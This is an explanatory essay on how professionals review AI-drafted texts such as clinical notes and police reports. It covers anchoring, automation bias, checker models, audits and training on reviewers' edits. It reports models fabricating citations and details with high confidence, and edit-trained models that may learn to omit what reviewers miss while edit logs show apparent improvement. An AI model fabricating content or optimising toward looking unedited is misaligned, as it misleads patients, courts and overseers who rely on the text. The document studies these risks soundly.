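Defenders of human review reply that laboratory participants have no real stakes and don't know the client. If a doctor in an experiment accepts a wrong diagnosis, no patient is harmed and the doctor can't be sued for it. Some evidence supports this reply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had given paid online workers tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts tasks from their own work found much weaker effects, and all four studies that found no automation bias had also used experts on familiar tasks.

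Training or a sense of responsibility may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. The cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. But the experiment did not test whether people noticed when information was missing.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation, and software shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody had told the workers about it. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed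 a supervisor's approval to override it.

The workers had heard the call and could open the family's records, so they could check the score against their own information. A mediator who has followed the whole dispute is in a similar position, as is a social worker who made the visit. However, a score is much easier to disagree with than a page of fluent text. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. The study compared how often workers followed right and wrong scores, but it did not show that they caught most of the wrong ones.

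Clinicians who answer patients' messages don't seem to accept drafts blindly either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots seldom used the drafts and almost always edited the ones they used. These edits suggest that clinicians make an effort, but they don't show that clinicians catch errors, since a nurse may add a friendly greeting and leave the wrong dose in the next sentence.

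Reviewing is also harder in some ways at work than in an experiment. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, with no telephone or full waiting room. Few clinicians can spend that long checking a note. The lawyers and arbitrators whose false citations ended up in court had a lot at stake and still didn't open the cases they cited, though courts see only the instances where checking failed.

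Reviewers' knowledge of the client also varies with the job. A doctor who remembers the consultation, or a social worker who knows that the daughter never agreed to provide care, should find it easier to spot errors. Asylum officials who know the applicant only through a transcript, and Citizens Advice supervisors who see the adviser's question but never speak to the client, have less to compare the draft with, so the laboratory results are probably a better guide to how many errors they miss.

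## Does seeing a draft first change the professional's judgment?

A professional who knows the client well may catch every false statement in a draft, but the draft can still influence what they decide. Suppose a model writes another plan for Mr Weber, the man recovering from hip surgery. The plan is accurate and compares three ways of getting help to his third-floor flat by Friday. The social worker picks the best one and improves it. Without the draft, she might have asked whether he should spend a few weeks in a rehabilitation clinic first. Under the error model, this plan counts as sound because it contains nothing false and omits nothing from the referral.

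### Anchoring among professionals

Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgment. In a typical experiment, people compare a quantity with an arbitrary number and then estimate it, and those who saw a high number give higher estimates. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* gives the usual explanation that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect was weaker or absent when people saw a number without having to compare it with anything, but a reviewer has to engage with a draft.

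Professional experience doesn't prevent anchoring. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges decided how much compensation to award for a serious injury. Half of them first ruled on a motion claiming that the case fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, while the others awarded $1,249,000. According to *The debiasing paradox*, anchors have a stronger effect when they seem legitimate and relevant, and a prosecutor's recommended sentence influences even judges who consciously dismiss it. A model's draft is about the case at hand, so its effect is probably closer to that of a prosecutor's recommendation than to that of a random number.

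The best evidence from everyday practice comes from US veterans' hospitals. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of 100,000 patients with a history of heart failure who came to an emergency department short of breath. In a small fraction of visits, triage staff mentioned heart failure in the reason for the visit. Doctors were a third less likely to test these patients for a blood clot in the lung, another cause of breathlessness, according to UCLA Health's *"Anchoring bias" can delay testing and diagnosis by physicians*. Yet clots were equally common in both groups over the next 30 days. Doctors seem to have tested less because of the triage note, even though it was accurate. The study did not assign the notes at random, so the patients may have differed in other ways.

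In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive a false diagnosis before a simulated emergency. Of these 23 physicians, 65% reached the right diagnosis, compared with 95% of the others. Only six of the 23 settled on the false diagnosis.

### Do edited replies resemble the draft?

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, tested whether seeing a draft first changes a professional's judgment. Six cancer doctors in Boston each answered 26 invented patient messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 messages. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

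Two other doctors sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. The mix of content in the edited replies did not differ detectably from that in the drafts, but it differed clearly from that in the doctors' own replies. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts contained more background information, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things got worse. They less often included instructions to come in or a description of what the doctor would do next. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own.

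Another explanation is that the doctors only had to make each draft acceptable, not rewrite it as their own. A doctor could leave in five sentences of harmless advice without any effort and without thinking differently about the patient. This explains the extra advice better than it explains the missing instructions to come in, because a doctor who thought a patient needed an appointment would have had a good reason to add that instruction. The study used six doctors, invented patients and a fixed order of tasks, so it gives reason for concern that drafts change decisions but doesn't establish how often they do.

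Later work in real hospitals has measured how much of the draft clinicians keep. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages, and those who kept more than a tenth of it reused about 86% of its words. But they could ignore any draft they disliked, so the high overlap may mean that they chose drafts that already matched what they wanted to say.

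Tone may survive editing more easily than content. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a primary care study in which some physicians kept a draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. Some physicians found the drafts too nice and too focused on visits. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) also found more positive language in AI drafts than in health professionals' replies. The complaint about visits contrasts with the findings in Boston, where the drafts recommended appointments less often than the doctors did. The direction of influence can evidently vary between systems, so a hospital has to examine its own drafts to learn which way they might influence its staff.

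The overlap between a draft and a final text also depends on which one it is measured from. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate experts edited an AI draft into a longer report. Most of the draft's sentences had a counterpart in the report, but most of the report's sentences had none in the draft. The experts clearly wrote much of the report themselves, though they may still have organised it around the model's points.

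### Writing with an opinionated assistant

None of these studies of edited texts checked what the writers believed afterwards. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

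*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which biased autocomplete suggestions also shifted the writers' attitudes. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In both cases the assistant offered text while people were writing, whereas a reviewer usually receives a finished draft. The participants also weren't professionals working on their own cases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model's suggestions anchored crowdworkers who were labelling ambiguous material, but it doesn't establish whether experts would be better at resisting this effect.

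### Who should go first?

If seeing a draft anchors reviewers, an obvious remedy is to have them record their own view first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the software's results together with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the results and could then revise it.

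*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the diagnosis trial mentioned earlier, reports a similar experiment with a language model. In the trial, 27 doctors saw GPT-4's opinion before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first.

| | Model's view available from the start | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' agreement with the software | 91% | 89% |
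| Radiologists' accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Their accuracy on clearer findings when the software was right | 96% | 94% |
| Their accuracy on clearer findings when the software was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Their median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Doctors' diagnostic score | 85% | 82% |
| Their mean time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The overall agreement figures understate the effect, because most findings were absent and their absence was easy to agree on. When the software flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own diagnosis first. The gap came mostly from findings that weren't urgent. For critical findings it was only two percentage points, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

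Recording a view first made the radiologists less likely to follow the software, whether it was right or wrong. On the clearer findings, seeing the software's results from the start raised their accuracy by two points when the software was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. At face value, seeing the results first improves accuracy if the software is right more than two-thirds of the time. The differences are too uncertain to rely on that threshold, but as in the error model, resisting the software does more harm when the software is more accurate.

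The doctors' results fit this. GPT-4 did at least as well on its own as either group, so following it was unlikely to lower their scores. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, but the doctors who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Those who answered first also took slightly longer, a difference that became significant only when Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

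The radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the software disagreed. People without special training seem more flexible. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants who had first judged whether a group of faces looked happy or sad changed their answer in about a third of disagreements with the AI. A first opinion can itself become an anchor. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which summarises earlier experiments, likewise reports that experts who decide first make less use of AI advice, even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

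The order also affects the model if it can read the reviewer's answer. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list still included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first. When the model went first, its list matched all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group in only 3%. This suggests that the model's second opinion partly repeated the doctor's own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that this influence can help as well as harm. A mediator who wants an independent suggestion could write down their own plan but keep it out of the prompt.

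Much of this evidence does not concern LLM drafts. Professionals edited such drafts in the patient-message studies and the climate report. The doctors in Everett's study received a model's opinion, but not a text to sign. The writing-assistant studies used language models, but their participants were mostly members of the public. The software in the radiology research classified images, and the anchoring research on judges and emergency doctors involved no AI. None of these experiments randomly assigned professionals to record a view either before or after reading a full draft that they then had to edit.

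None of them gave judges a model's tentative ruling either, so critics of the Los Angeles pilot are relying on an analogy. The Los Angeles Times quotes the district attorney making the same complaint about law clerks who suggest an outcome before the judge has taken a position. *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews research on a simpler tool, risk scores in criminal courts, and concludes that the scores have had little or no effect on pretrial detention and sentencing decisions. But these scores, like those at the child welfare hotline, are easier to reject than fluent text.

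### When the influence helps

Seeing a draft can also improve the professional's judgment. A 34-word reply from a busy cancer doctor may leave out what the patient should do if the fever returns, and the model's draft may include it. In Everett's trial, one group of doctors answered before seeing the model's opinion. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

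It can be hard to tell whether a reminder informs a professional or biases them. In *Nudges for Judges*, some judges read a list of plausible negative consequences of prison before choosing a sentence. They imposed an average of 61.6 months, compared with 65.2 for those who did not read the list. A supporter would say the list reminded the judges of something they should always consider. A critic would ask why there was no list of the consequences of releasing someone too early. A draft ruling raises the same problem because, even if both sides agree that everything in it is true, it has to mention some considerations before others.

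The largest field experiment with judges found no obvious harm. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT with training on how to use it, the second received the assistant with only general training, and the third had no access. Courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, while appeals fell slightly. The researchers found little change in gender or religious bias in the judges' writing.

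This is reassuring about AI assistance in general, but it does not test anchoring. The judges mainly used the tool for legal research and help with writing, and their training encouraged them to improve and summarise texts with it rather than generate whole ones. A judge who asks for a clearer version of their own paragraph has decided what to say before seeing the AI's text.

### More uniform texts

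When several professionals edit drafts from the same model, their texts may become more alike. The Boston doctors agreed on the content of their own replies barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.10), but agreement rose to 0.52 when they edited drafts. Agreement among the radiologists was also slightly higher when they saw the software's results from the start (0.55 compared with 0.49).

Greater uniformity can be fairer. Patients with the same symptom, or neighbours with the same complaint, should not be treated differently depending on which doctor or mediator is available. Everett and colleagues also found fewer very low scores among doctors who had used the model, so a patient was less likely to get very poor advice.

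But similar texts can contain the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors each give bad advice in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, a patient who asks both will get bad advice from both in 1% of cases. If both approve the same model's draft, that figure could be as high as 10%, and the second opinion would add nothing. Uniformity can also hide real differences between cases. *The debiasing paradox* describes research finding that the American sentencing guidelines pulled sentences towards the middle of the recommended range regardless of the facts of the case.

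People affected by a decision are unlikely to notice how much of it came from the model. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered an algorithm alone less fair than a human judge, but this gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally.

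### Losing practice at first drafts

Professionals who only edit drafts may, over several years, become worse at deciding what a text should say. Martin (2026) argues in *The AI Law Professor* that lawyers do their most important thinking in front of a blank page. His article is an opinion piece on a legal technology company's website, but social work researchers make a similar point about case notes. A mediator who has chosen from suggested questions for five years may struggle to think of their own without a screen.

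None of the experiments above lasted long enough to test this. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) provides weak evidence. Researchers who did not know where an abstract came from made fewer changes on average if AI had written it, largely because it read well. Those with doctorates instead made more changes to the AI abstracts. Perhaps years of writing had taught them what to look for. But people with doctorates differ from others in many ways, and more editing isn't always better.

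If that explanation is right, the risk is greatest for trainees. A doctor who wrote thousands of notes before using AI drafts can compare a draft with what they would have written, but a trainee who has edited drafts from the first day can't. The trainee's notes may look as good as the experienced doctor's for years because the same model drafts both, so a supervisor would have to ask for a note written without AI to see the difference.

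## What makes review more reliable, and can the edits improve the drafts?

Source links, blanks, second readers and audits help reviewers catch more errors. Developers can also improve the drafts by training the model on the reviewers' edits, but the model then also learns from any errors the reviewers missed.

### Links from each statement to its source

Source links, like those in the discharge-summary system LCDS, take the reviewer straight from a sentence in the draft to its source. Such links would have saved the officials who tested the asylum summaries a lot of searching.

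*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests models' answers to clinical questions in stages, checking whether each factual claim has a citation, whether the quoted words appear in the source, and whether the quotation alone fully supports the claim. A simple program can search for the exact words, but the last check takes judgement. If a draft says that a patient takes warfarin and links to the doctor's words "we could think about warfarin", the draft is wrong even though the quotation is real. According to the paper, professionals may not have time to open the sources, and readers often treat the presence of a citation as proof.

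*HoT* (2025) tested a similar aid, in which the model highlights the facts from a question that it uses in its answer. People judged whether 240 answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right, half with highlights and half without. The highlights made checking faster, and people recognised more of the correct answers. But with highlights they caught only 54.8% of the wrong answers, which was fewer than without them and little better than chance. The test used puzzles rather than professional documents, but the result fits the dermatology experiment, where cited sources made wrong answers more persuasive.

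Links run from the draft to the source, so they don't reveal what the draft omits. Software could also list the parts of the source that no sentence in the draft uses. For a long consultation, that list might have more than a hundred entries, mostly small talk, which would make an important one, such as a remark about fainting, hard to find.

### Marking uncertain passages

Software can also highlight the passages most likely to be wrong. In one method, the model writes the same text several times and the software compares the versions. If three versions give a dose of 5 mg and two give 50 mg, the software marks the dose. *SpanUQ* (2026) instead estimates uncertainty from the model's internal activity while it writes. Either way, the reviewer can check a few phrases closely instead of rereading everything.

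*SpanUQ* points out that a reader who sees some passages highlighted may wrongly assume that software has checked the rest. The problem is worst for confident fabrications. A model that invents the same allergy in all five versions looks certain, so a method that compares the versions won't mark the allergy. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models can fabricate with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge.

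Marking errors in drafts could make review worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors and a reviewer who reads everything with equal attention catches 60. If software marks 50 of the errors, the reviewer might catch 45 of those but skim the unmarked text and catch only 10 of the other 50, for a total of 55. The detection rate in the marked passages would be 90%, so the tool would look successful to anyone who checked only those.

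### Blanks and planted errors in police reports

Axon, an American body camera company, sells Draft One, a program that writes police reports. According to the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, the officer selects a recording, the software transcribes the audio, and an OpenAI model turns the transcript into a first-person report. The officer can edit the report before swearing that it is true.

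The program doesn't use the video, so it has no information about what a suspect looked like. Axon therefore instructs the model to leave a bracketed blank wherever a detail, such as the suspect's height, seems to be needed but is missing. The officer has to fill in the blanks and sign off on the report before submitting it. This is a clever way to deal with some omissions, because the officer sees a gap on the page instead of having to remember that something is missing.

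However, the model leaves a blank only where it detects a gap. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, raises the case of a person who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. If the model writes that the person agreed or confessed, no blank warns the officer. EFF also notes that officers can quickly delete a blank instead of filling it in.

Software can go further and plant an obvious error that the officer has to remove. If a report says that a shoplifter escaped on a giraffe, an officer who submits it unchanged clearly hasn't read it. But an officer who finds the giraffe may delete it and stop reading, and finding it doesn't show that they would notice a wrong house number. A plausible planted error would test attention better, but it could end up as evidence in a criminal case if the officer missed it and the software failed to remove it. Safeguards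 can also fail. According to EFF, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass its protections against submitting unread reports.

The evidence that Draft One saves time is mixed. EFF reports that some police agencies found no real saving, while others praised the program even though their own data showed results varied within the department. Axon's evidence on quality comes from a double-blind study with 24 experts, including district attorneys. Police Magazine reports that the experts rated the program's reports as good as or better than officers' own for completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. These measures don't include factual accuracy, and an expert who reads only the report can't tell whether the suspect really said "yeah" as an answer.

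The evidence that blanks reduce fabrication is better in scientific writing. *Paper Pilot* tested two commercial models on passages for which the approved sources were not sufficient. Without special rules, the models fabricated up to 25% of their citations and never pointed out a gap. With rules that tied every claim to approved evidence, they fabricated none and left visible placeholders instead. This was a favourable test, because a program can look up whether a cited paper exists but not whether a daughter has agreed to care for her father.

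### Questions, second readers and time

A blank prompts the reviewer to supply missing information, and software can also prompt reviewers with questions about text that looks complete. A reviewer can answer "Have you checked the allergies?" with one click without checking, but has to think back to the visit to answer "Which allergies did the patient report?", provided the draft isn't visible to copy from. A mediator could answer "What are you asking of John in this message, and what are you asking of Jane?" before sending it. The most demanding version is to have reviewers record a view before seeing the draft, as the veterinary radiologists did. Questions like these probably work best when they are few and concern likely errors, because a doctor who answers the same ten questions 20 times a day will soon do it without thinking.

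Another option is to add a second reader. Suppose the first reviewer catches 60 of 100 faulty drafts. The 40 that remain are harder to catch, so a colleague might find only ten of them and let 30 through, compared with 16 if the colleague also caught 60%. Even more may get through if each reader relies on the other to be careful.

A second reader helps most if they know something the first doesn't. With Caddy, for example, the supervisor knows the rules and the adviser knows the client. Under an earlier edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, officers submit their reports to a supervisor for review. A supervisor who wasn't at the scene can notice a contradiction, but would have to watch the video to notice a false confession. In mediation, five of the 21 professionals whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed already ask colleagues for guidance in difficult cases. If confidentiality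 allows it, a colleague could read a draft from Jane's point of view while the mediator reads it from John's.

Careful checking takes more time than most schedules allow. In *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), nurse practitioners assessing changes to hospital summaries took 22.5 hours to make 75 judgements, each on a single edit, or 18 minutes per judgement. At 18 minutes per note, a doctor with 20 notes a day would spend six hours checking them.

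An organisation can limit the number of drafts per reviewer or reserve time for checking. Spending three minutes checking each of 20 notes takes an hour a day, far more than most clinicians save with an ambient scribe. Reviewers given fewer drafts may also spend the time they gain on other work. Reserving time for checking still seems reasonable, but there is little evidence on how many errors it would prevent.

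### A second model as checker

A second model can check every draft at low cost and without fatigue. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that compares clinical text written by a model with the patient's electronic record. This task is difficult because people also disagree about what a record supports. Jeong and colleagues looked at 236 statements from a related dataset and found that the clinicians who had checked them were unanimous on only 63%.

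*SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested a model instructed to detect fabricated passages. This detector found at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as fabricated (74.9%). GPT-5.4 then classified the missed passages and attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the human labels. If that is right, and the other labels are correct, the detector found about 89% of the real fabrications. But the 89% figure depends on one model's judgement of another's misses. The remaining misses were mostly overgeneralisations and unsupported details, which a tired reviewer is also likely to miss.

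A checker helps less if it misses the same errors as the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer misses 40 of 100 errors and the checker misses 25. If their misses are unrelated, about ten errors get past both. If the reviewer also misses everything the checker misses, 25 get past both. Two models can share mistakes too. Simhi and colleagues found that high-certainty fabrications are consistent across models, so using a checker from another company gives less protection than one might expect.

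The same problem arises when the drafter and the checker share a source. If a transcript says "hypotension" where the speaker said "hypertension", a checker that reads only the transcript can't catch the mistake, however capable it is. It would need the audio or the patient's blood pressure readings.

A checker without the right source may judge only how convincing the text looks. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), three models rated 108 answers that three systems gave about rare diseases. The models couldn't assess whether the citations were verifiable until the researchers gave them separate data about the citations. The paper concludes that without such data, the ratings measure "surface plausibility, not actual verifiability". For this reason, *Paper Pilot* lets a model recommend changes but never approve a claim. A person makes that decision, but a busy person may treat "no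 problems found" as approval.

### Random audits and the first draft

In an audit, someone other than the reviewer compares a random sample of signed texts with the recording or file. The audit usually comes too late to protect the people in the sample, but it shows how many errors remain after review. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from complaints, which reveal only the errors that somebody noticed.

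Auditors need large samples when errors are rare. If an auditor checks 100 notes and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Measuring the share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch is even harder, because 100 notes may include only a couple of faulty drafts. At 20 minutes per note, checking 100 notes would take about 33 hours.

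An auditor can also repeat the reviewer's mistake. An auditor who reads the signed note first will probably look for evidence supporting its statements and may miss the same omission. It is better to listen to the recording and write down the important facts before opening the note.

The auditor also needs the first draft to find out what the reviewer changed. In 2025, EFF found that Draft One didn't store the first draft, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager explained that the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. If a report contained a false statement, nobody could tell from the record whether the officer or the model had written it.

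The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the disclosure it requires in each one.

In July 2025, California's legislature was considering SB 524, a bill that would require police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. EFF argued that Axon's Draft One couldn't comply. The contents of the *Draft One User Guide* (2026) now include an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", which suggests that police agencies can keep first drafts.

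### From edit log to training data

Once an organisation stores both the AI draft and the edited version, it can also use them to improve later drafts. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* says the company is building a way for Draft One to learn each police agency's style and formatting rules from the edits that officers make consistently. Learning only style is cautious, because an officer who prefers "vehicle" to "car" is unlikely to teach the model anything false.

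*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes several ways to train a model on logged edits. The simplest is to train it to reproduce the edited text. Developers can also train it to prefer the edited text to the draft, or measure how much each draft was edited and train the model to produce drafts that need fewer changes. All of these methods assume that the reviewer's final version is better than the draft, which is usually true. Some also assume that it is good, which is less certain.

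### SALT: learning from each word

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) describes an early method for clinical notes, Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training (SALT), developed with data from the scribe company Abridge. A model summarises part of a conversation, and a doctor or human scribe edits the summary. A program then aligns the two versions and labels each word as kept, deleted or added. Training makes the model less likely to produce the deleted words in that context and more likely to produce the kept and added ones.

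In one of their examples, the draft says "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the edited version says "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The program labels "patient" and "aspirin" as kept; "takes", "one" and "daily" as deleted; and "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" as added.

During training, each word adds a penalty that depends on p, the probability the model gives it:

penalty for a kept or added word = −log p

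penalty for a deleted word = −log(1 − p)

The penalty is 2.3 when the model gives a deleted word a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, so the model becomes less likely to repeat what the doctor removed.

Yao and colleagues had 215 notes from ten physicians and trained a small model on 70 of them. They scored its new summaries by how closely the words matched the edited versions. The model scored 57.8 out of 100 with ordinary training on the edited text and 58.4 with SALT, a difference within the margin of error. Adding older training data, which helps a model retain what it learned before, raised the SALT score to 60.4. Without the older data, the model trained with SALT repeated about 5% fewer of the words that physicians had deleted than the model with ordinary training did.

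SALT also did better than a common preference-training method that compares whole texts. That method works poorly for small edits because most words are the same in both versions. As *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) explains, it rewards many words in the preferred text while penalising the same words in the other. In the physicians' data, only about 6% of the words had changed.

These scores measure how closely a summary resembles what the physicians signed. If a physician overlooked an error, a model that repeats it gets a higher score. Yao and colleagues also warn that the log doesn't show whether someone changed a word because it was wrong or because they disliked it.

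### A correct dose and a missing allergy

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes 5 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and that penicillin once made her throat swell. The AI draft reads, "Blood pressure well controlled. Takes amlodipine 50 mg daily." The doctor corrects 50 to 5 and signs. The note now has the right dose but still omits the allergy.

SALT correctly makes "50" less likely and "5" more likely. It also labels every other word as kept and reinforces it. It can't penalise the missing allergy, because neither version mentions it. If the signed note used for training ends after "daily", the model also becomes more likely to stop there and omit more important information from the conversation.

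The other methods don't solve the problem. Preference training compares two texts that both leave out the allergy, so it can't teach the model to include it. If developers penalize drafts for being edited, a future draft with the right dose and no allergy gets a perfect score as long as the doctor doesn't edit it.

One careless review will hardly change a model trained on doctors' edits. But a hospital collects thousands of notes, and doctors tend to miss the same kinds of things, such as an allergy that the patient mentions in passing. The model may then make fewer of the errors that doctors notice and more of the ones they miss. The edit log would show steady improvement, because doctors would find fewer errors to correct.

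### PRELUDE and CIPHER: learning preferences in words

A system can also learn from edits without changing the model. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents PRELUDE, a framework in which the system infers a user's preferences from their past edits, and CIPHER, an algorithm for doing this.

When a new task arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier tasks, for example the five closest, and retrieves the preferences it inferred for them. It combines these into one description and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes a draft and the user edits it. CIPHER counts the pieces of text the user inserted, deleted or replaced. If the number is above a set threshold, it prompts the model to infer a preference that would explain the edits and stores the result for next time. Otherwise, it stores the preference it had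 just used.

For a mediator, the stored description might be "prefers open questions and never suggests a sum". The mediator can read and correct it, which would be impossible if the preference were stored only as millions of numbers inside a model. The description would also show troubling habits, such as "usually asks John to compromise first".

Across 200 tasks, CIPHER cut the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. But the user was another copy of GPT-4 with a list of preferences, such as bullet points or a casual tone. This simulated user left a draft unchanged if the style was right, so the experiment shows that the method can learn style but gives little evidence about accuracy. When three people later edited some of the summaries to match given preferences, they left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those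 from a system that knew the preferences from the start.

The threshold would cause trouble with a careless reviewer. If a doctor signs a draft without reading it, CIPHER counts no edits and stores the preference behind the draft as if the doctor had confirmed it. The next similar draft will follow the same preference, which will stay uncorrected if the doctor doesn't read that draft either.

### What clinicians' edits teach a model

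Jeong and colleagues, several of them also from Abridge, studied the opposite problem, in which the reviewer adds something true that the model couldn't have known. They estimate from a set of 30,000 patient visits that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one addition or change that the model's source material doesn't support. For example, a doctor may add a penicillin allergy that she remembers from last year but nobody mentioned today. This improves the note, but a model that trains on it may learn to write "allergic to penicillin" for patients who never said so.

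Some unsupported edits have little to do with the conversation. One clinician interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* records the severity of patients' illnesses partly to keep the hospital's expected death rate accurate. A model trained on such edits could easily learn to describe patients as more seriously ill without learning when this is justified.

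Because real edit logs are private, Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial log from 5,821 hospital stays. Three small models drafted summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited them to match the content and style of clinician-written summaries. The researchers then trained each model on its edited drafts.

| Model | Match with clinicians' medical terms (0 to 1), before and after | Accuracy score (1 to 5), before and after |
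|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.229 to 0.359 | 2.32 to 2.14 |
| Qwen | 0.253 to 0.380 | 3.39 to 1.94 |
| Llama | 0.290 to 0.363 | 2.92 to 1.95 |

After the training, all three models wrote summaries that looked more like a clinician's but were less faithful to the patient's records, so a company that measured only the resemblance would have concluded that the training worked.

To remedy this, the researchers filtered the edits. They used GPT-5.5 to split each pair of texts into individual edits and check whether the patient's earlier notes supported them, then undid the unsupported edits and trained on what remained. The models kept much of their improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared how well the records supported the models' summaries for ten hospital stays. They judged the original model better than the one trained on raw edits in eight cases, and the model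 trained on filtered edits at least as good as the original in nine.

Ten cases are very few, and the method depends on a model to decide which edits count. GPT-5.5's judgments of whether the records supported an edit matched clinicians' about 78% of the time for one of the models. Its judgments of whether an edit was only a personal preference matched experts' 52% of the time, so developers can't yet rely on it to tell errors from matters of taste. Some edits may also have looked unsupported only because the dataset lacked the relevant notes.

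The filter would keep the corrected amlodipine dose, because the patient had mentioned it, and would remove an allergy that the doctor added from memory. But it can't protect a model from reviewers' omissions. If the patient mentioned an allergy and the doctor overlooked it, the filter can't restore it, because there is no edit to examine.

Jeong and colleagues suggest similar work on legal experts' edits. Mediation would be harder, because its texts are confidential and often have no correct version. A mediator who is unknowingly biased would edit drafts to favour one party, and every method described here would treat those edits as improvements.

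### What a low edit rate means

A reviewer who changes very little may have received good drafts or may not have read them, and the edit log looks the same in both cases. A company that wants to reduce editing can't tell from the log which happened, so careless reviewers make its product look better.

Suppose two doctors each sign 100 notes and edit ten, and every edit corrects a real fault. Among the 90 notes each leaves unedited, Dr Adams misses one faulty note and Dr Brown misses 15. Dr Adams therefore catches ten of 11 faulty drafts, a detection rate of 91%, while Dr Brown catches ten of 25, or 40%.

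An auditor can tell them apart by checking 30 of each doctor's unedited notes against the recordings. On average, the auditor would find five faults in Dr Brown's notes and fewer than one in Dr Adams's. The auditor should also check some edited notes, because a doctor who fixes the spelling in every draft but never checks a dose would have a high edit rate and a low detection rate. The auditor has to finish before the hospital deletes its recordings, which OLVG does within a week.

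The audited notes can also serve as training data. Yao and colleagues trained their model on only 70 notes, and an auditor could check that many in about three working days at 20 minutes each. The corrected amlodipine note would contain both the 5 mg dose and the penicillin allergy, and a model trained on it would learn to include doses and allergies.

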